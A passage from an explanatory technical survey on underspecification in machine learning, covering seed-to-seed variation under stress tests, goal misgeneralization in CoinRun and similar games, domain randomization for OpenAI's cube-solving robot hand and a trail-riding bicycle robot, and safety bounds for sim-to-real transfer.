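Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Each infected person may be infecting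 0.3 others a day for 10 days, or 0.6 others a day for 2.5 days, since 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.6 − 1/2.5 both equal 0.2. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population has the 10-day illness at once, compared with about 6% for the 2.5-day illness.

A program that fits β and D to the early counts returns one such pair, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that its starting guess for D determines which one. Epidemiologists resolve this with outside information, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

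A neural network has millions of unknowns, called weights. Its training also starts from a guess, a set of random weights determined by a number called the *random seed*. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on the same data several times with different seeds, and the copies scored almost the same on held-out data. They then ran *stress tests*, which test a model on inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness.

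The Google researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which shared the same earlier training on a much bigger image collection and differed only in the final stage. The stress tests included distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses, in percentage points.

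| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The copies also gave different answers far more often than one would expect from their matching scores. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

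However, most of the damage was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three. Retraining shows that training does not determine exactly how badly any one network will perform on coarse pixels, but it does not explain why all the networks perform so badly on them. It also finds only some of the rules that fit the training data, because the copies share a design and a data set and therefore much of their inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method conservative.

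### Two medical classifiers and a language model

The same team tested a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Such a network is most useful in clinics with few specialists, where the cameras may differ from those that took the training images. The researchers made 10 copies that differed only in the random weights at the start of the last training stage. They compared the copies by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

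The AUC varied more between copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. Smaller samples produce more variation, but after allowing for sample size, the researchers found that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease to a similar degree, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth type. A hospital with the new camera could have received either copy, and could not have learned of this difference from the held-out results.

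The evidence is weaker for a second network, which classifies skin conditions. The accuracy of its 10 copies varied more within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 test images, chance alone would produce at least that much extra variation only about 3% of the time. For another, with 437 images, the extra variation was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results are still a useful warning, because patients with these skin types were already in the test set. Average accuracy on new samples from the same population can therefore hide how a model performs on one group.

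For text, the researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person identified by profession or to somebody else, and the wording alone determined which. The researchers measured how closely each copy's preference for "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in the profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different kinds of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design.

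A stress test result therefore applies to one trained copy, so developers who want to compare two designs need several copies of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this to medical imaging. It builds on an estimate that 86% of papers on medical image classification had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming an improvement. That estimate left out differences between seeds, and preliminary simulations show that researchers need stronger evidence when those differences are included.

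### Why a larger held-out test does not help

Suppose two copies of a policy behave identically except in a set of conditions A, which the training distribution produces with probability p. Their success rates on fresh draws from that distribution can then differ by at most p. A held-out test of m fresh draws contains no case from A with probability (1 − p)^m, and the copies then get identical scores. If one box in a million leaks, a test with 10,000 boxes has about a 1% chance of including a leak. If the simulator has no leaks, p is zero, and the copies get the same score on a held-out test of any size. Likewise, p was zero for images from the fifth camera, because training had used none.

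The copies get slightly different held-out scores because they make mistakes on different examples. Developers could keep the highest scorer, but among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that copy was probably just lucky, since scores on ordinary photographs differed by about as much as chance would produce if all the copies were equally good.

Held-out scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model will do on a new population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks, to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out data from British people. The correlation between their ranking on that data and their ranking on people outside that group was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The link was stronger for a few stress tests. Copies of BERT that did better on a held-out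 test of reasoning about sentences also tended to do better when the text had spelling mistakes, with correlations of about 0.4.

A held-out test gives developers a sound estimate of average performance on new data from the same distribution. To choose between copies of a model that score equally on it, they need inputs on which the copies differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that decides between two such models. Measuring accuracy under new conditions may not reveal how they differ. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), two models that used different input features stayed similarly accurate on data from a different period, yet assigned systematically different values to the quantity they were meant to measure. A test that separates two known models also does not exclude a third rule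 that no training run has produced.

### The coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and other obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well policies handle levels they did not train on. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want, but the coin is always at the far right.

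Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with widely varied layouts, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. But going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward favored neither. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

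Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. A policy keeps its skills in a new condition but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. "Goal" here describes behavior. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal.

They also show why this can be worse than a loss of skill. Their agent earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order and lost points for a wrong order. In training, it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and lost more and more points, whereas standing still would have earned about zero.

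A raw success rate can hide the problem, because an agent can collect the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their policy collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. They show one level in which the character jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

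Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the agent, trained together, had learned different goals. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", and both goals fit the training levels as well as "get the coin" did.

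### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained new policies with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of the levels, the policies missed the coin much less often, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

A small loss of reward produced this change. If moving right collects a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, a policy that ignores the coin misses it in at most 45% of levels with randomly placed coins. These levels make up 2% of training, so the policy loses at most about 0.9% of the available reward.

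The same kind of remedy worked in another game, in which Shah and colleagues' agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also collect shields, which are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw situations without monsters and did not do this.

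These remedies worked because the researchers knew what to vary. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout and obstacles but not in the position of the coin. The coin's position was therefore an unmodeled factor for a policy trained on them, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

Randomizing the coin's position also leaves other ambiguities. If the coin is always yellow, "go to the coin" and "go to the yellow thing" still earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar pair of rules in a maze, where a policy learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because following color and following shape earned the same reward in training. Developers would have to know which one they meant and vary the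 other during training.

Some underdetermination in science is permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so no observation could decide between the two. The ambiguity about the coin is temporary. A single level with the coin in a new place can resolve it, but somebody has to think of that level.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have usually been in this position. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's and Newton's, also supported the theories that eventually replaced them, which nobody had thought of yet. He infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Critics question how much the historical record can prove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unresolved. There is more direct evidence of such rivals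 in trained policies. CoinRun's designers built the game to study generalization, but it still allowed a rival rule that became obvious only when somebody moved the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the learning system find the rival rules itself. Their algorithm compared images from the training levels with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without reward information from the new levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for collecting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the correct one, and after further training the policy collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Some of the authors work at the company that owns the algorithm, and the team tested it on one game. The algorithm needs data from the new condition, as does the method of Goel and colleagues, which stops a policy when the rules that fit its data conflict.

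### Larger models and more diverse training

The evidence on model size is older and thinner than the evidence on training diversity. D'Amour and colleagues' comparison dates from 2020, and its larger network, BiT, is small by current standards. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and two copies of it disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. Accuracy varied less between BiT's copies than between ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. BiT also learned from far more data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and data. It supports the view that scaling up reduces errors in new conditions, but not that it removes the differences between copies.

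In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined how much diversity is enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the right one, as in CoinRun with a moved coin. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and so at most α on average. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, the policy with the wrong goal counts as good enough. Their theorem shows that training can then return this policy, but whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

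They tested this in three small maze games. In one, the goal was to reach a piece of cheese, which usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary domain randomization, policies kept heading for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A second game, in which the agent used keys to open chests, also needed about 10%. In a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares in CoinRun, and developers have no formula for the share a new task needs.

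Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested regret-based training methods. A policy's *regret* on a level is the gap between the return it gets there and the best return any policy could get. These methods repeatedly estimate regret and train more on the levels where it is large. A policy that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so even rare levels of that kind come up more and more often. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable does nearly as well as possible under any change in how often the levels occur.

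In the experiments, regret-based training usually worked better than domain randomization. With 1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with every regret-based method tested learned to find the cheese in the corner game, where domain randomization had failed. The most flexible method, given the exact best score for each level, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. But developers rarely know the best possible score, and when this method had to estimate it in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than plain domain randomization.

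The proof covers only levels that training can reach, and it assumes that the reward is correct on them. When none of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner, the method succeeded only in a version that could create such levels by editing others. If every reachable level has the cheese in the corner, a policy that heads for the corner has no regret on any of them, so training does not correct it.

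## OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand: wide variation and partial transfer

The training methods above correct only failures that can come up in training, so an obvious response is to train across as many conditions as possible. The strongest case for this approach is a robot hand that turns the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand.

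Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The learned part of the system had to rotate the top face a quarter turn and flip the cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another, the policy, moved the fingers. The policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

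### How the ranges widen

Instead of leaving the ranges to the engineers, OpenAI's algorithm, *automatic domain randomization*, sets them according to how well the policy is doing. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the physical robot, so every range begins with zero width. While the policy trains on draws from the current ranges, the algorithm repeats three steps:

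1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its range. The other parameters take random values from their own ranges.
2. It runs the policy in that environment and records how many moves the policy completes.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, that end moves outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves inward.

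For example, if the box-pushing policy still succeeded with 3-kilogram boxes, the upper limit in training might rise to 3.1 kilograms. By the end of the cube training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. The cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

Widening the ranges gradually also makes learning faster. On a simpler task, rotating a solid block to a requested orientation, the researchers trained other policies from scratch on fixed ranges. Those policies took longer to learn when the ranges were wider.

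### What the simulator varied and what it left out

The engineers still had to decide which parameters the simulator would have. They varied object sizes, friction and gravity, along with two effects the physics software lacked, the delay before a command takes effect and the slack in the motors. They added noise to the policy's measurements, and for the camera network they varied lighting, camera angles, surfaces and backgrounds. They also used random neural networks to disturb the simulation, as a stand-in for physical effects they had not modeled.

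The real cube was harder to represent. Small plastic tabs hold its pieces together, the pieces press against one another, and the cube deforms slightly. When a face is a little out of line, it may snap back into place or block the next turn, depending on the brand of cube. The simulated cube was made of 26 rigid blocks with beveled edges, and the blocks could overlap slightly under force. The researchers matched it only roughly to a physical cube, and wrote that "there is no way we can accurately capture the object in simulation". They relied on varying the simulation to compensate for its inaccuracy.

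### Ten trials on the real hand

Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand, all using the same randomly generated scramble. The hand started from a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full scramble took 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips), and half of it took 22. A trial ended after 50 moves, when the hand dropped the cube, or when 128 seconds passed without a completed move.

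| Policy | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, months | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic widening, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy, face angles from cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

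The results in the first four rows come from trials with a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angle of each face. When the cameras had to supply the face angles too, the best policy never finished the full scramble.

The researchers measure how wide the ranges are by averaging the natural logarithm of each range's width. The best policy scored 0.479 and the policy with hand-chosen ranges scored at most −0.569, so the best policy's ranges were on average at least e^1.048, or about 2.9, times as wide. But the best policy had also trained for months with more computing power. Only the first two rows are a fair comparison, and neither of those policies completed half a scramble.

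The block task gives better evidence that wider variation helps transfer. Two policies had the same training time and settings, except that one used hand-chosen ranges and the other used ranges that widened automatically. In simulation, the first averaged 42.5 successful rotations out of a possible 50 and the second averaged 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. The simulated test therefore ranked the worse policy higher. It drew its environments from hand-chosen ranges, so it tested that policy only on conditions much like those of its training.

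Even the best block policy did much worse on the real robot than in simulation, averaging 32.0 successes over 10 real trials and 46.7 over 500 simulated ones. An older policy had averaged 18.8 successes on a real robot in the team's previous work, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers reran it on their updated robot. They think changes to the hand and the simulation were responsible.

The effect of randomization is clearest in the camera network. Without randomization, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, it was off by about 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 8 degrees on real ones.

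### Memory and adaptation

Akkaya and colleagues suggest why training with false values of gravity would help a hand that will only experience the true one. They propose that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment in a very wide distribution, but that a network with memory can do better by working out during the episode what kind of environment it is in. The researchers call this unprogrammed skill emergent meta-learning, and engineers know the same process as system identification.

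OpenAI's researchers tested whether the policy adapts to its conditions during a trial by running 10,000 simulated trials of repeated flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones, which settled at roughly 4 seconds each. The cube's awkward starting positions could also have slowed the first flip, so the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial and changed nothing else. The next flip was slower and the ones after it sped up again, as expected if the policy was adapting.

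In another test, the researchers randomly changed all the physical parameters mid-trial. The policy slowed down again, and it was more likely to fail than after losing its memory. The researchers think it was still choosing actions that suited the old physics. A leaking box would mislead the box-pushing policy in the same way.

OpenAI also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial and more than 80% accurate a few seconds later. Predictions of the cube's mass were only 50–60% accurate, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns a cube slowly. On the block task, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as the training ranges widened.

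This is good evidence that wide training produced a policy that adapts. However, these tests took place in simulation, with parameters redrawn from the training ranges, so they show adaptation to new values of parameters that the simulator included. The real hand's partial success suggests that this adaptation also helped with some effects the simulator lacked. The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not cover such effects.

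The researchers also tested the real hand under disturbances they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips in every case, although the researchers did not measure how often it failed. Training had varied friction and geometry, both of which a glove changes, and this may explain some of the success. The tests cover only this hand and these disturbances, so they do not show what would happen if a tendon stretched or a face of the cube jammed. Even without a disturbance, the hand failed to complete the full scramble in 8 of 10 trials.

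### A bicycle robot on a forest trail

More recent robots also show large gains and remaining failures. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a self-balancing two-wheeled robot to ride a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. It learned in simulation on 46 kilometers of computer-generated trail, with random shoves and randomly varied friction, mass and center of gravity. On the real trail, it uses cameras and laser sensors to map the ground ahead and mark which parts are trail.

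The researchers also trained a policy without any randomization or sensor noise. In simulation under those same conditions, it survived more runs than a comparable randomized policy at all five difficulty levels, including 88% against 78% at the hardest. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

With randomization, the robot rode 130 laps in a row around an indoor track. Outdoors, the team recorded 79 runs over four days, and all but two ended in a fall. Leaving out one bad day, the median run covered about 74 meters, and the longest covered 242. Six runs together covered nearly all of the 969-meter trail. On the trail's upper section, the robot averaged about 2.3 times the speed the researchers estimate for a human operator driving the robot there.

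Jenelten and colleagues sorted 67 of the falls by cause:

- In 23, the robot left the trail.
- In 20, a wheel slipped on dry gravel.
- In 14, the robot hit a narrow obstacle such as a root or a thin trunk.
- In 10, the map was wrong, for example because tall grass appeared in it as a solid barrier.

The team randomized friction over a cautious range, but the robot still slipped. The narrow obstacles were a different problem because they were too small to appear in the map, and more varied training cannot teach a policy to steer around something it has no information about.

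The robot did badly on April 24. Since the first tests on April 8, the trees had grown new leaves and the grass had flowered. The robot's map now marked 12% of the path it drove as impassable, up from 3%, and the median run on the lower trail fell from 77 meters to 25. The team stopped after 10 runs. They filmed the trail again, retrained the part of the vision system that recognizes it, and improved how the map fills in missing areas. On May 8, the median on the lower trail was 74 meters.

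The simulation for an indoor stunt course left out another factor, damage to the robot. During development, the robot sometimes hit the front edge of a staircase with its rear wheel as it landed. This landing worked in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tires and broke rims and even carbon frames. After months of adjustments, a policy that succeeded in 99% of simulated runs succeeded in 8 of 10 real ones.

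### Familiar parts in new combinations

A condition can also be new because it combines familiar features in a new way. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated racing drones to copy an expert flying through a series of gates. Each task combined one of eight tracks with one of three gate sizes, and 20 of the 24 combinations were flyable. They trained on 14 of these, which included every track and every gate size, and tested on the other six, which contained 30 gates.

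A baseline policy that received no information about the track or gate size passed 3 of the 30 held-out gates (10%), but it also passed only 16 of the 74 gates on the tasks it had trained on. The tracks use the same layout of gates in different orders, so a policy that does not know the track cannot reliably tell which gate comes next. A network that received both pieces of information passed 29 of 30. The 10% figure therefore mainly reflects missing information and is not a clean test of how well randomized training generalizes.

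The number of training combinations mattered once it was small. When Mitra and colleagues trained on only 8 of the 20 combinations, again including every track and gate size, the informed network passed 2 to 9 of 58 held-out gates, depending on the training run. When they randomly hid each piece of information from the network 10% of the time during training, it passed 21 to 29.

Each feature of these held-out tasks was within the training range, but the tasks were not fresh draws because their combinations of features could never occur in training. Automatic domain randomization avoids this gap by drawing each parameter independently, so any combination of values within the ranges is possible. With many parameters, though, training can visit only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Splitting the range of each of the puck experiment's 95 parameters into just a lower and an upper half gives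 2^95 combinations, or about 4 × 10^28. Success on the combinations not visited depends on the policy correctly combining what it has learned.

Mitra and colleagues prove that seeing each value once is enough if the factors are nearly independent in a specific sense and the network accurately estimates the effect of each one. In their races, the track mostly determines the route and the gate size mostly determines the speed. To test the independence assumption, they changed the expert's flying so that its speed depended on a particular interaction of track and gate size. A policy that added up the separately learned effects then passed 11 of the 30 held-out gates, down from 26. In a preliminary test with camera images, the drones also flew at a venue absent from training. Policies given information about the task succeeded 37% of the time there, compared with 63% at the training venues.

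## A simulator close to reality that still approves an unsafe policy

The robot hand and the bicycle robot both failed partly because their simulators left things out or got them slightly wrong. A more accurate simulator helps, but accuracy alone does not make a policy safe. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) constructs a three-state example in which every simulator is very close to reality and the trained policy stays within its safety limit in all of them, but breaks the limit in reality. The paper also proves a bound on how badly the policy can break the limit, and proposes a training method based on that bound.

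### A budget for harm

In this setup, the policy receives a *reward* at each step for making progress and may incur a separate *cost* for something undesirable, such as hitting an obstacle. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward among those whose total cost stays within a fixed *budget*. With domain randomization, both totals are averages over the randomized simulators.

A discount of 0.9 means that a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later, 0.81 two steps later, and so on. A cost of 1 at every step after the current one adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

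### The three states

A robot starts in state 0 and chooses one of two actions. The action takes it to state 1 or state 2, where it stays forever. Every step in state 1 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other two states bring neither. State 1 could be an arm pushing hard, which moves boxes but wears out its gears, and state 2 could be a stalled arm.

The total cost of an action is its chance of leading to state 1, multiplied by 9. The budget is 4.95.

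| | Chance of state 1, simulated | Cost, simulated | Chance of state 1, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 55% | 4.95 | 60% | 5.40 |
| Action 2 | 50% | 4.50 | 55% | 4.95 |

The trained policy takes action 1, which earns more reward and just fits the budget in simulation. In reality its cost is 5.40, about 9% over the budget. Only a policy that always takes action 2 is safe in reality.

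The simulator is 0.05 away from reality in *Wasserstein distance*, the measure As and colleagues use. This is the least work needed to turn one prediction into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For either action, correcting the simulator's prediction means moving 5% of the probability from state 2 to state 1, one unit away.

All the simulators in this example are identical, so neither more episodes nor a different training distribution would change the result. The construction works for any distance up to 0.25. At a distance of 0.01, the policy still exceeds its budget by about 2%.

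The example sets the budget exactly equal to the simulated cost of the higher-reward action. Training tends to produce the same situation whenever reward and cost rise together, because a policy that leaves some of the budget unused gives up reward. A policy that uses the whole budget has no slack, so a small simulator error in the wrong direction puts it over the limit.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

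Engineers could leave some slack on purpose, but they would need to know how much. The bound that As and colleagues prove answers this in terms of the mismatch between simulator and reality. With discount γ, it can be written as

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL × (discounted total of the mismatch along the policy's path).

The mismatch at a step is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state. L is the most that the future real cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Each step in the simulator puts the robot in a slightly wrong state. If that state is a distance δ from the correct one, the cost from there on is wrong by at most Lδ. This error takes effect one step later, so it is multiplied by γ, and the errors from all the steps add up.

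In the three-state example, a robot in state 1 has a future cost of 10 (1 now and 9 later), and a robot in state 2 has none. These states are one unit apart, so L is 10. The mismatch is 0.05 at the first step and zero afterwards, because the robot stays where it lands. The extra term is 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, and the bound is 4.95 + 0.45 = 5.40. This equals the real cost, so nobody could prove a smaller bound from the same information.

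Small errors can add up over a long task. If the mismatch were 0.05 at every step, with L still 10, the extra term would be 4.5, nearly as large as the whole budget. L can also be very large. For example, when a robot walks beside a staircase, a difference of a few centimeters can determine whether it falls.

The formula uses the path the policy takes in simulation, so a policy can lower its bound by keeping to states and actions that the simulator predicts well. The training method builds on this.

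### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

If engineers knew L and the mismatch, they could add the extra term to the cost during training. In the three-state example, this would add 0.45 to the cost of each action. In simulation, action 1 would then have a cost of 5.40, which is over the budget, and action 2 would have a cost of 4.95, which is within it, so training would choose action 2, the safe action.

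Nobody knows the mismatch in advance, so As and colleagues use the disagreement between randomized simulators as a substitute. Training runs as usual, with one addition at each step:

1. The algorithm gives the current state and action to several other simulators, each with its own random parameters.
2. Each simulator predicts the next state.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds the variances together.
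4. It multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost of that step.

In the box-pushing example, masses range from 1 to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6. If the arm pushes with 20 newtons, the lightest and most slippery box accelerates at about 18 meters per second squared, and the heaviest and roughest at about 0.8. The simulators' predictions differ widely, so the step carries a large penalty. A push of 1 newton moves none of the boxes and carries no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from pushing harder than necessary. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the differences between predictions generally grew with the force of the action and were greatest when the pole stood nearly upright.

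The extra predictions take little computing time. In three simulated walking and running tasks, groups of eight or more simulators kept the policy within budget.

### Tests on a race car and a four-legged robot

The team trained policies for two real robots entirely in simulation. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target among obstacles. It received a penalty for leaving the arena and for touching an obstacle, and the obstacle penalty increased with the car's speed. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received a penalty of 1 for every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where its legs might collide. The team ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

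On both robots, the policies trained with plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware, while the policies trained with the penalty met it in both settings. The car also did its task better with the penalty, because the policy without it often drove past the target. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and the real robot. The Go1 result was the same with a different learning algorithm.

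These trials are good evidence that plain randomization was unsafe here, because the violations were large, but weaker evidence that the penalized policies are safe, because a handful of trials could easily miss a rare, severe collision.

The researchers also compared the penalty with reducing the budget during training. For the race car, they cut the budget to 7.5 and then to zero. This lowered the real cost, but not enough, and the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero budget. A smaller budget amounts to the same penalty everywhere, so it discourages the policy from entering states that the simulator predicts well as much as states it predicts badly.

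The team used simulation to find a plausible range for the weight λ, then tried the largest value on the real robot and lowered it until the real cost roughly matched the budget. As and colleagues point out that if the starting weight is large enough, even the first run is safe, and the real data only improve performance. But the weight needed depends on how wrong the simulator is, and they rely on the engineers' prior knowledge to judge that.

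### When the simulators leave out the same thing

Further tests used a second simulator in place of reality. Policies trained with plain randomization exceeded the budget in all six tasks, while the penalized policies always met it. In the race-car task, the test simulator included the forces between tires and ground, which all the training simulators left out. The penalty was the only method tested that kept the car within budget. Widening the randomized throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9 did not make plain randomization safe.

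So disagreement among the training simulators can protect a policy from an effect they all omit. This is plausibly because they disagree most when the car drives fast, which is also when tire forces matter most, so a slower car avoids both problems. But this protection depends on the omitted effect being important in the same situations as the randomized ones.

In the leaking box example, by contrast, none of the simulators includes a leak, so their predictions cannot differ about one, whether there are eight simulators or 128. The penalty may make the arm gentler in general, but it gives no incentive to handle a box differently when it is losing weight.

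The formal guarantee for the method has two parts. The first is that a policy is safe in reality if it meets its budget with a penalty at least as large as the true extra term. This follows directly from the bound. The second part has to connect disagreement with mismatch, and the proof relies on three assumptions:

- The set of possible states is bounded, which is reasonable for most robots.
- The real dynamics are within a distance ε of the average of the simulators, and so is each simulator. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce a next state to which the average simulator gives probability zero.
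- The predictions of the next state always have at least some minimum spread.

Under these assumptions, the mismatch is, with high probability, at most a constant times the disagreement, plus a term proportional to ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. Adding simulators does not shrink the ε term. A large enough λ can compensate for it, because the third assumption keeps the disagreement above zero everywhere, but how large λ must be depends on ε, the unknown distance to reality.

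As and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance underestimates any mismatch. They regard a minimum spread as a mild requirement, because many real systems are noisy. But noise in the simulators is not evidence of their errors. In the three-state example, the simulators are identical, yet their sampled predictions still vary by chance. The variance is about 0.2475 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, however far reality is from the simulators, and the unsafe action gets a slightly smaller penalty than the safe one.

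The setup also assumes that reality and the simulators have the same set of states. A state that records only the box's position and speed omits the amount of water left inside, so the real next state depends on something that no simulator represents.

### A bound for a reality inside the family

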